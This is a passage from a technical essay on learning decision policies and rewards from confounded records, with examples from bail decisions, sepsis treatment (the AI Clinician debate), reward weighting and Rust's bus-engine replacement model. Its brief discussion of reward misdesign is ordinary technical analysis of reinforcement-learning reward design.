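Every patient in the drug example has a recorded outcome. In other settings, the decision determines whether anyone sees the relevant outcome. A judge deciding on bail has to consider whether a defendant would return to court if released, but if she jails the defendant, nobody finds out. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

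Machine-learning researchers call such outcomes selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, which they call verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, data from those patients alone will give a biased estimate of a simpler test's accuracy.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied the problem with data on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, using information such as age, current charge and criminal record. They then asked what would have happened if the city had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk.

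In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could reduce crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Both figures require the algorithm to release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If the judges had noticed something in the courtroom that the records omit, such as a defendant's behaviour, the jailed defendants could have been riskier than their records suggested.

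To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose that two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. An analyst can take the lenient judge's 90 and ask the algorithm to jail the 10 it considers riskiest. If 8 of those 10 had failed to appear, only 10 failures would remain among 80 released defendants, compared with the strict judge's 14. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90. (These numbers are invented too.)

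In the New York data, the algorithm did better than the stricter judges in this comparison. For the same increase in jailing, its choices reduced crime by roughly twice as much as those of the second most lenient fifth of judges. This result uses outcomes that actually occurred, so it is better evidence of the algorithm's ability to rank risk than the simulation is. But it only covers rules that jail more people than the most lenient judges did, so it can't confirm the 41.9% figure, which depends on releasing people whom judges had jailed. The judges may also have cared about more than court appearances.

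*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. When judges see more than the records contain, it gets a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of scoring errors. To get a single answer, it must assume that outcomes are missing at random given the records and that there is overlap.

Some settings have no equivalent of the lenient judge. Doctors who predict whether a patient will recover neurologically also make treatment decisions that determine which recoveries anyone can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses ordinary accuracy measures when the outcome is certain, and otherwise compares predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. Those guesses may be the best evidence available, but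 a model that matches them may just share the experts' errors.

### Randomised assignment and instruments

The most reliable remedy for a missing confounder is to assign the treatment at random, because a coin toss doesn't depend on severity or on anything else the hospital failed to record. In a trial with 500 patients in each group, we would expect about 77.5% to survive with the drug and 70% without it. The margin of error on the difference would be about 5.4 points either way, so this result would show that the drug helps, but its effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 points.

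The trial would also lead to about 7 or 8 more deaths among the 1,000 patients than ordinary practice, because the doctors were already giving the drug mostly to the patients who gained most from it, and assigning it by coin flip would undo this. Nobody would know about the extra deaths beforehand. Zhao points out that researchers can quickly randomise messages from a health app, but that randomising a high-risk treatment would be unethical.

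Without a trial, an analyst may be able to use an instrument, something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. Athey's example is a firm that wants to know how its price affects sales. Demand affects both, so the raw data don't isolate the effect of price. But if the price sometimes changes because the firm's input costs have changed for reasons unrelated to demand, the analyst can estimate the effect from those price changes alone. The resulting model may predict sales poorly, because the analyst has deliberately ignored most of the variation in price.

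Decision makers with different habits can also serve as an instrument. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for this method, mentions doctors, bail judges, patent examiners and loan officers. The method requires random assignment of cases to decision makers, and the assignment must affect outcomes only through the decision. The estimated effect is then

cov(leniency, outcome) / cov(leniency, treatment)

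where leniency is the share of cases in which the decision maker grants the treatment.

Suppose the hospital has two doctors and assigns patients to them at random. Dr A gives the drug to 60% of her patients and Dr B to 40% of his. Survival is 75.25% among her patients and 73.75% among his. The estimated effect is the difference in survival divided by the difference in treatment rates, or 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 points. This estimate is correct even though it doesn't use severity.

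This estimate is much less precise than the trial's. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the random error by five, so the analyst needs about 25 times as many patients for the same margin of error. The estimate also applies only to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. It equals the overall average here because I chose the numbers so that half of those patients are severe. If the doctors disagreed only about severe patients, the estimate would be 10 points.

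The assumptions can also fail. If Dr A checks on her patients more often, some of their extra survival comes from her attention and not from the drug. Bias also arises when there are many doctors with few patients each, because a doctor's measured leniency then depends partly on the patient being studied, which reintroduces the confounding. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator built to avoid this bias.

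### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without a trial or an instrument, an analyst can still use the records to rule out some answers. At the hospital that didn't record severity, 335 of the 1,000 patients took the drug and survived. If the 500 untreated patients had taken it too, anywhere from none to all of them might have survived, so survival from treating everyone lies between 33.5% and 83.5%. By the same reasoning, survival from treating nobody lies between 41% and 91%. The drug's effect is therefore between −57.5 and +42.5 percentage points.

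These bounds need no assumption about confounding, but they are too wide to be very informative. With two actions and an outcome of 0 or 1, the range for the effect is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes that hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most some number Λ. These odds are the probability of receiving the treatment divided by the probability of not receiving it. Half the hospital's patients took the drug, so the recorded odds were 1. The true odds were 4 for severe patients and ¼ for mild ones, which corresponds to Λ = 4.

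The limit on the odds also limits the weights. With Λ = 4, each patient's weight must be between 1.25 and 5, and the weights must average 2. To find the worst case for the drug, the analyst gives as little weight as possible to treated patients who survived and as much as possible to those who died, and does the opposite for untreated patients. Reversing this gives the best case.

| Limit on hidden confounding (Λ) | Drug's effect on survival, in points |
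|---|---|
| 1 (none) | −15 |
| 1.5 | −26.3 to −5 |
| 2 | −36 to +2.3 |
| 4 | −46.9 to +24.4 |
| No limit | −57.5 to +42.5 |

The conclusion that the drug is harmful holds only if Λ is below about 1.8. A doctor who knows that severe patients were far more likely to get the drug would reject such a low limit. The analysis would therefore keep the hospital from abandoning a useful drug, although it would not show that the drug works.

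*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises analysts to trust an evaluation when the range is narrow and to collect more data when it is wide. But a narrow range is a reason to trust the evaluation only if Λ is large enough, and analysts can't determine Λ from the records. They can roughly gauge it by checking how strongly the recorded factors affected treatment and asking whether a missing one could plausibly matter as much.

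Bounds can also guide the choice of a policy. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model to find policies with the best worst-case welfare, or the best worst-case improvement. But choosing by the worst case can lead to bad decisions. With Λ = 4, treating everyone guarantees a survival rate of only 41.9%, while treating nobody guarantees 55%, so a hospital choosing between the two this way would withhold a drug that saves lives. It would do better to leave the decision to its doctors, since it already knows that 74.5% of their patients survive.

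### Learning a cautious policy from confounded records

The same idea extends to sequences of decisions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the Bellman equation so that it gives a lower bound L(s,a) on the value of each action:

L(s,a) = P(a|s) { r̃(s,a) + β Σ p̃(s′|s,a) max L(s′,a′) } + (1 − P(a|s)) { r_min + β min max L(s′,a′) }

Here P(a|s) is how often the recorded decision maker chose a in state s, and r̃ and p̃ are the average reward and the transition probabilities in the records. Each maximum is over the next action a′, and the minimum is over the next state s′. When the decision maker chose a, the equation uses the recorded reward and transitions. When they chose something else, it uses the lowest possible reward, r_min, followed by the worst possible next state. For a single decision about the drug, with severity missing,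 L is ½ × 67% + ½ × 0 = 33.5%, the same lower bound as before.

The researchers tested this on twelve Atari games. A strong program played with the full screen visible, and the learning programs were given records of its moves and scores with part of the screen hidden. In Pong, a form of table tennis, the hidden part contained the opponent. The strong program tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the records than they were.

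A standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate Q(s,a), lost almost every point at Pong and scored −20.8. The version with the lower bound scored 21.0, slightly above the strong player's 20.8. Over the twelve games, the new method averaged 1.04 times the strong player's score in the same game, while two standard versions trained on the same kind of records averaged 0.10 and 0.09 times that score.

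Confounding probably doesn't explain the whole gap in scores. The researchers also trained a standard network on its own play, with the same parts of the screen hidden. Its data had no confounding because it chose its own moves, yet it averaged only 0.13 after the same million steps. The new method also updates its estimate for every action at each step, so it may learn faster. The hidden parts of the screen were ones that the strong player looked at but, in the researchers' view, didn't need, whereas a doctor's hidden information may be essential to choosing the right treatment.

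The lower bound for an action is calculated using the worst possible outcome wherever the recorded decision maker did something else, so it also favours whatever they usually did. Suppose that the hospital recorded severity but is worried about some other confounder. For a single decision, the bound for mild patients is 0.2 × 95% = 19% with the drug and 0.8 × 90% = 72% without it. For severe patients it is 48% with the drug and 10% without. The cautious policy therefore gives the drug to severe patients and withholds it from mild ones, as the doctors usually did. In Atari the recorded player was an expert, so staying close to its habits worked well. But if the doctors are wrong to withhold the drug from mild patients, the method will repeat their mistake.

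## Choosing the outcome and its weights

Suppose a hospital had complete records and knew exactly what the results of two treatment policies would be. Under policy A, 10% of patients die and the average stay is 8 days. Under policy B, 11% die and the average stay is 6 days. The hospital still can't tell which policy is better until somebody decides how to weigh deaths against days in hospital.

Let w be the number of hospital days that count as much as one death. The loss per patient is 0.10w + 8 under A and 0.11w + 6 under B, so A is better if w is greater than 200. For every 100 patients, A prevents one more death than B and uses 200 more hospital days.

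### Where a weight can come from

Most people think a death is worse than 200 days in hospital, which favors A. But beds and nurses are limited, and the hospital could use those 200 days for other patients. Economists often compare such outcomes in money, estimating the value of preventing a death from people's decisions about risk.

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $700 a year more. Each year, ten thousand people in the riskier job together earn an extra $7 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call the result, $700 / 0.0001 = $7 million, the value of a statistical life. The name is misleading, because the figure is the rate at which these workers accept money for a small risk, not a sum for which anyone has agreed to die.

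At $7 million per death, A is better as long as a hospital day costs less than $35,000. If a day costs $3,000, A's 200 extra days cost $600,000, far less than $7 million.

Estimates from wages have known biases in both directions. Dangerous work is often also dirty, noisy or tiring, and an analyst who attributes all the extra pay to danger will get too high a figure. Highly skilled workers can find jobs that are both safe and well paid, which makes the figure too low. Analysts often know the death rate only for a whole industry or occupation, and errors in measuring risk tend to shrink the estimated premium. Workers may also misjudge the risk, and those who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their wages are a poor guide to what a frightened patient would pay.

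Selective publication may matter more than any of these. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, found that negative and statistically insignificant estimates were less likely to be published. Correcting for this lowered the average estimate from wage studies by 70–80%.

An 80% cut would turn $7 million into $1.4 million, and A would still be better. But suppose mortality under B were 10.1% instead of 11%. Preventing one death would then take 2,000 days, or $6 million, so A would be better at $7 million per death and B at $1.4 million. Working out the value per death at which the choice changes is a useful first step, because even a badly biased weight is sometimes accurate enough to choose between A and B.

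Government decisions can also reveal weights. In 1987 the United States let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate roads from 55 to 65 miles an hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the states that did so saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices. If those states knew how much time they would save per additional death, they valued a life at no more than that amount. A traffic planner could use this figure to compare delay with collisions, but it reflects the judgment of state governments rather than of the people at risk.

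Weights could also come from a contract. In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose a reward for managing chronic diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The reward has tiers modelled on a US government payment scheme, which sets targets for minimum improvement and for full control of the disease. They argue that this gives their weights external validity. It shows that a real payer uses similar targets, but not that patients would choose the same weights. The simulations also used only synthetic patients.

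Programmers who write a reward by hand also set an exchange rate between outcomes, often without working out what it implies. Suppose a self-driving car receives 1 for each kilometre and −100 for a crash. Staying parked is worth 0, so driving scores higher than staying parked for any car that crashes less than once every 100 km. Human drivers crash far less often than that. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Most of those they could test for this problem gave a higher total to a drive that ended in a crash than to a car that never moved.

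### Cost in place of need, and clicks in place of satisfaction

A carefully chosen weight does not help if it applies to the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that a large US teaching hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy for need because sick people tend to need expensive treatment.

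The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, compared with 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed.

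The researchers found this error because they had a separate measure of health. Testing the software against new cost data would not have exposed it. When they trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-scoring group, compared with 14.1% for a similar model that predicted costs. The new target is still a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

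Clicks and likes are a similarly flawed measure of what people want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose.

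The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. A company that wants its users to see opposing views would have to give that outcome a weight of its own.

### Outcomes missing from the reward

A reward can measure one outcome correctly and leave out others that matter. Kleinberg and colleagues call the resulting error omitted-payoff bias, a serious possibility in their study of a bail algorithm. Besides missed court dates, judges may care about violence, racial disparities, or how jail would affect a defendant's job and family.

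Suppose two defendants are equally likely to miss their court date, and one of them is the only carer of a small child. A judge who jails only the other defendant has a sensible reason, but her choice looks arbitrary to an analyst who scores only court appearances. The analyst could misjudge her even while knowing exactly who would fail to appear, so the mistake doesn't come from confounding.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked the other outcomes they could measure. When the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did, every category of crime fell, including violent crime. They then required it to release the same share of each racial group, and it still reduced crime by about 23%, compared with 24.7% without that restriction. So the gain did not require more violent crime or a larger racial disparity. The algorithm's decisions could still have caused more hardship for defendants' families,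 which the data did not measure.

### Early outcomes in place of late ones

Some outcomes arrive too late to guide a decision. A job training programme may aim to keep people in work for decades, but the agency funding it must decide much sooner whether to continue. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one.

The method needs an older dataset that contains the early outcomes S, the late outcome Y and background characteristics X. The analyst uses it to estimate

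h(S,X) = E[Y | S,X]

which is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates h for everyone in a new experiment from their early outcomes. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the untreated group.

Suppose that, in the older data, 70% of people who had a job after one year also had one after nine years, compared with 40% of people who had no job after one year. A new programme raises employment after one year from 50% to 60%. The average index rises from 55% to 58%, so the predicted long-term effect is 3 percentage points.

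This prediction is correct only if the programme affects the late outcome entirely through the early ones, so that Y is independent of the treatment given S and X. A programme that pushed people into temporary jobs would violate this, because participants would be in work after a year but less likely than other workers to be in work after nine. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same in the older dataset and the new one.

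Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the method on a randomised job training experiment in California with nine years of follow-up. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual outcomes, because the index leaves out later ups and downs in employment unrelated to the programme.

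An analyst without nine years of follow-up can still check the assumption earlier, for example by predicting the effect on employment in the third year and comparing the prediction with the result. The California result is encouraging, but early employment is very closely related to later employment. Blood pressure today may be a much worse predictor of whether a patient will be alive in three months.

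### The AI Clinician

Researchers estimating a reward function for sepsis treatment must choose between early and late outcomes. Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described a program that recommends doses of both. They trained it on intensive care records from a Boston hospital, where they had data on 17,083 admissions.

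The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. The program makes a recommendation every four hours. Its reward is almost as simple as in chess. It is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days, −100 if the patient has died, and 0 at every step before the end. The discount factor is 0.99, so a late death counts nearly as much as an early one.

They then evaluated the program on 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals, where the records covered only deaths in hospital. The doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's policy 84.5. The program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%.

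The figure of 84.5 is hard to believe. With survival scored at 100 and death at −100, it corresponds to a death rate of about 8% at most, but 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. Different doses of two common treatments would therefore have cut deaths by at least roughly half. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had all failed for 10 to 15 years.

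In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues objected to both the reward and the evaluation. Doctors use fluids and vasopressors to correct low blood pressure within hours, and neither treatment cures the underlying infection. The reward gives no credit for restoring blood pressure, so in their view the program can't learn how the drugs and blood pressure are related. It might, for example, learn to give vasopressors to patients whose blood pressure is normal.

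In the original evaluation, a policy of giving nobody any drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. Jeter and colleagues blamed this partly on the weighting estimator, which relies on patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. If two doses were equally common, a patient who received the other dose in one four-hour period counted about 1/2,400 as much as one who always received the recommended dose. A program can score well by recommending something unusual for the sickest patients, because their deaths then get little weight.

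They also built their own version of the program, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For hours, it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proves little. That seems fair, especially since knowing when not to start a drug is part of the problem. They also defended the reward, saying they had chosen 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients". Randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and in others they cited, improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival.

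Their answer about the policy of giving no drugs is less reassuring. They explained that the estimator discards anyone who received a drug, so it evaluates this policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. That makes this one bias unlikely, but by their own account the estimator, which also produced the 84.5, can compare policies using different kinds of patients.

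Komorowski and colleagues argued that the program avoids rare decisions, citing the 513 of 750 states in which more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the treatment it recommended. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had received it. The researchers agreed that the program was far from ready for use and would need clinical trials.

Three of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which gives advice for such studies. Zhao cites it as recommending that researchers justify their states, actions, time steps and outcomes clinically before comparing algorithms. Singh and colleagues draw a more specific lesson from it, that a program learning only from a final outcome will exploit any shortcut in the data, including accidental patterns created by the way the records were made.

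The AI Clinician's reward, like a survival score for the stroke drug, leaves out how well patients recover. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) points out that survivors differ in their health and life expectancy at discharge.

### Adding intermediate rewards

Many later researchers reward changes in the patient's condition during treatment. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, says the usual healthcare reward combines short-term scores of how ill the patient is with long-term outcomes such as survival. *TECM* (2025), a study of the blood thinner heparin in sepsis after surgery, argues that rewarding only the final result is not enough.

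In *medDreamer* (2025), the intermediate reward uses the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, and blood lactate, which often rises when tissues are short of oxygen. At each step the program receives

a · 1{SOFA unchanged and above 0} + b · (change in SOFA) + c · tanh(change in lactate)

and it receives a further reward at the end that depends on survival. The function tanh keeps a large jump in lactate from swamping everything else. Clinicians set the constants a, b and c in advance, and these are weights in the same sense as w. Suppose survival counts 15, death −15, and each point of SOFA 0.125. A death is then as bad as 240 points of organ failure, ten times the highest possible score.

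Another approach uses a statistical model to set the rate. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a neural network trained to predict each patient's probability of death from current measurements, and rewards any fall in the log-odds of death. A fall in the probability from 20% to 10% gives a reward of about 0.8. But as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns, that probability depends on what the doctors in the records usually did. Patients with a dangerous but treatable condition may have a low predicted risk because doctors nearly always treat it. The reward credits a new policy with that low risk even if the policy would withhold the treatment.

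Intermediate rewards can also speed up learning without changing the objective, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Take any function Φ(s) that rates how promising a state is, and add βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Over a stay of T steps, with discounting, everything in the middle cancels and the additions sum to

β^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If Φ is 0 once the stay is over, only −Φ(s_0) is left. No treatment can change the state in which the patient arrived, so the best policy remains the same.

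A bonus for every hour of stable vital signs lacks this property. A program could go on collecting the bonus by keeping a patient stable but no healthier, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept circling its three targets. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) believe this happens with some hand-written rewards, although their evidence is indirect.

Their own system, medR, has a large language model write the reward function, with clinicians checking which measurements it uses. The reward at each step is

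βΦ(s′,t+1) − Φ(s,t) − λC(a)

where Φ scores how close the patient's measurements are to healthy values, C(a) is the cost of the treatment, which rises with its intensity, and λ is the weight on that cost. Φ shrinks as the stay goes on and gives less credit for measurements that are out of date.

This term resembles the harmless addition above, but it is not added to a survival reward. The whole objective is the total over a stay, which equals the discounted final value of Φ minus its starting value and the penalty for treatment. A death therefore affects the total only if it changes the last measurements or the length of the stay. Xu and colleagues say that shrinking Φ forces the program to stabilise patients early. But the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so apart from any reduction in that penalty, an early recovery raises the total only if it leads to an earlier discharge or a better final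 condition.

They compared several rewards on 7,501 sepsis patients, using the same learning method each time. For each resulting policy, the table shows how often it matched the doctors' choices among patients who survived, and its estimated score under a separate reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote.

| Reward used in training | Same fluid dose as doctors | Same vasopressor dose | Both the same | Score |
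|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 30.0% | 78.0% | 25.4% | −45.3 |
| SOFA only | 33.2% | 78.5% | 27.5% | −13.1 |
| Survival and intermediate rewards | 33.0% | 78.4% | 27.5% | −17.7 |
| medR, written by GPT-4 | 33.8% | 78.5% | 27.7% | −12.4 |
| None (the doctors' own decisions) | | | | −54.5 |

Agreement with the doctors hardly changed with the reward. The policies could still differ from one another, since two policies can each match the doctors a quarter of the time but on different occasions. The scores varied much more than the agreement did, which suggests that the choice of reward did change treatment substantially. Xu and colleagues also report that the hand-written rewards tended to produce higher doses than medR, as one would expect, since medR penalizes treatment.

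Xu and colleagues take the survival reward's weak results as evidence against it, but neither measure shows which policy would save more lives. The AI Clinician was meant to improve on doctors, so disagreeing with them isn't necessarily a fault. The score depends on the rewards DeepSeek-R1 generated, which may well resemble those another language model would generate. Xu and colleagues describe medR's score as 77.3% higher than the doctors'. That percentage is the rise from −54.5 to −12.4 divided by 54.5, and it isn't directly related to the number of deaths.

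*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a similar design. It compares a survival reward with two hand-written physiological rewards and one learned from clinical notes, using the same algorithm, network and settings for each. This lets readers attribute differences between policies to the reward, but it doesn't show which reward is right.

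The choice of reward terms can also prejudge a medical question. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a test-bed of simulated patients, uses a reward based on SOFA with a penalty for vasopressors. The AI Clinician, which was rewarded only for survival, recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. Researchers were supposed to learn from the data whether that is good advice, but a penalty on the drug biases the answer toward using less of it in advance. Vasopressors have side effects, so some penalty may be reasonable, but its size needs its own justification.

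Wang and colleagues keep lactate out of the reward and report it as a separate measure of safety. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) makes lactate a constraint, with a cutoff of 8.5 mmol/L. A constraint suits outcomes that should never be traded for others, because, as Zhao warns, a program may accept even a very large penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere. But somebody still has to choose the cutoff, and under the constraint alone, a lactate level of 3 is no better than one of 8.

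Zhao recommends that researchers report, as a main result, how sensitive a policy is to its reward. If a small change in the weights leads to very different treatment, the study has found a problem with its reward and has not found the best policy. The hospital with policies A and B could follow this advice by publishing the threshold of 200 days per death alongside its choice, so that readers who would set a different weight can see whether that weight would change the choice.

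## Estimating a decision maker's reward from choices

A hospital that can't decide how many bed days count as much as a death could look at the trade-offs its doctors already make. An analyst needs a record of each situation and what the doctor did in it, but doesn't need recorded rewards. The analyst then looks for the reward function that best explains the doctors' choices.

### The softmax choice rule

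Under the Bellman equation, one action is usually best in each state, and a person who always takes the best action does the same thing whenever that state comes up. The pump owner's records therefore showed only which action she preferred.

Most people choose less consistently than the Bellman equation predicts. Harold Zurcher, who looked after the buses in Madison, replaced one engine after 82,400 miles and another after 387,300. If he had followed the equation and considered only mileage, he would have replaced every engine at the same mileage. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) explains the variation by assuming that Zurcher knew things that were not in the records. For example, a driver might have told him that a bus was running well, or the service bays might have been full.

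In this model the reward of an action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the decision maker sees before choosing but the analyst never sees. The decision maker takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The analyst can therefore calculate only the probability of each action, which depends on the distribution of the shocks.

Rust assumed that each shock is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)), apart from a shift that makes the average zero. Its great attraction is that it leads to a simple formula. Write Q₁, Q₂ and so on for the values of the available actions. Action 1 is best if its total, Q₁ + ε₁, equals some number x and every other total is lower. The density of the first total at x is e^(Q₁−x) exp(−e^(Q₁−x)), and the chance that action j has a lower total is exp(−e^(Qⱼ−x)). Multiplying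 all of these together gives

e^(Q₁) · e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)), where S = Σ e^(Qⱼ)

and integrating over x gives e^(Q₁)/S. If σ is the scale of the shocks, the general result is the softmax choice rule, which Hoki also used for his shogi professionals:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The sum runs over every action a′ available in the state. The same assumption gives a formula for how good the best action will be on average, before the decision maker has seen the shocks:

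V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Together these two lines form the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smoothed one, and the two equations agree as σ shrinks to zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that repeated substitution converges to a single solution for this equation too.

Suppose the pump owner's choices follow this rule. She replaces a worn pump about 5% of the time if σ = 1 and about 26% of the time if σ = 3. An analyst who saw the 5% rate could infer that running the pump was worth about 3σ more to her than replacing it. The analyst couldn't infer σ itself, because doubling every reward and every shock would leave her choices unchanged. Analysts therefore usually set σ to 1 and measure rewards in that unit.

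Let θ stand for the unknown numbers in the reward function. The likelihood of the records is the probability that the model gives to everything in them:

L(θ) = Π π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

The estimate is the θ that maximizes the product over every recorded decision by every person. This simple form requires the shocks to be independent across periods and to affect the next state only through the action. Rust admits this is a strong assumption. For example, if Zurcher could hear a failing bearing in March, he could probably still hear it in April, so the shocks in those two months would be correlated.

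### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and maintenance diaries for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, which provided 8,156 monthly decisions.

The state is the mileage since the last engine replacement, which Rust divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it with a rebuilt one. Leaving out the shocks, his rewards are

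r(x, keep) = −c(x)

r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

where RC is the cost of a replacement and c(x) is the monthly cost of running a bus whose engine is in interval x. This running cost covers fuel, maintenance and insurance, and also whatever Zurcher thought a breakdown would cost in lost goodwill. Rust had no records of breakdowns or of these costs, so he could estimate only their total. Adding the same amount to the running cost at every mileage would not change any decision, so he set c(0) to zero and estimated how the cost rises. In one of his two preferred versions it rises in a straight line, c(x) = 0.001θx.

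Rust first estimated the transition probabilities, which he could do without knowing anything about Zurcher's preferences. In a typical month a bus stayed in the same mileage interval with probability 0.35, moved up one with probability 0.64, and moved up two with probability 0.01.

He then searched for RC and θ with one computation inside another. The program tries a pair of values and solves the soft Bellman equation for that pair. The solution gives the probability of replacement at each mileage, and so the likelihood of Zurcher's recorded decisions. The program then tries a better pair, solves the equation again, and continues until the likelihood stops rising. At the end Rust re-estimated everything together, including the mileage probabilities. This is the nested fixed-point method. (A fixed point is a solution that comes back unchanged when put into the right-hand side of the equation.)

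Rust set β at 0.9999 a month. With repeated substitution, the program might have needed about 23,000 passes for each additional correct digit. Rust used a version of Newton's method instead, which solved the equation in two steps and took about a minute on an IBM PC.

He also estimated the model with β = 0, which describes a manager who considers only the current month. The table gives both sets of results, with standard errors in brackets.

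| | β = 0.9999 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, RC | 9.76 (1.23) | 7.31 (0.51) |
| Rise in running cost, θ | 2.63 (0.62) | 70.3 (10.8) |
| Log-likelihood | −6,055.3 | −6,061.6 |

Assuming that Zurcher ignores the future makes the estimated running costs rise 27 times as fast with mileage. With the estimates for β = 0.9999, a bus at 200,000 miles costs only about 0.1 a month more to run than one with a new engine. Paying 9.76 to replace the engine can still be worthwhile because a new engine saves money every month for years. If Zurcher cared only about the current month, he would not pay 9.76 to save 0.1, so the model could explain his replacements only by making old engines very expensive to run. The extra cost at 200,000 miles is then 2.8 a month, and he replaces the engine in about 1% of months at that mileage.

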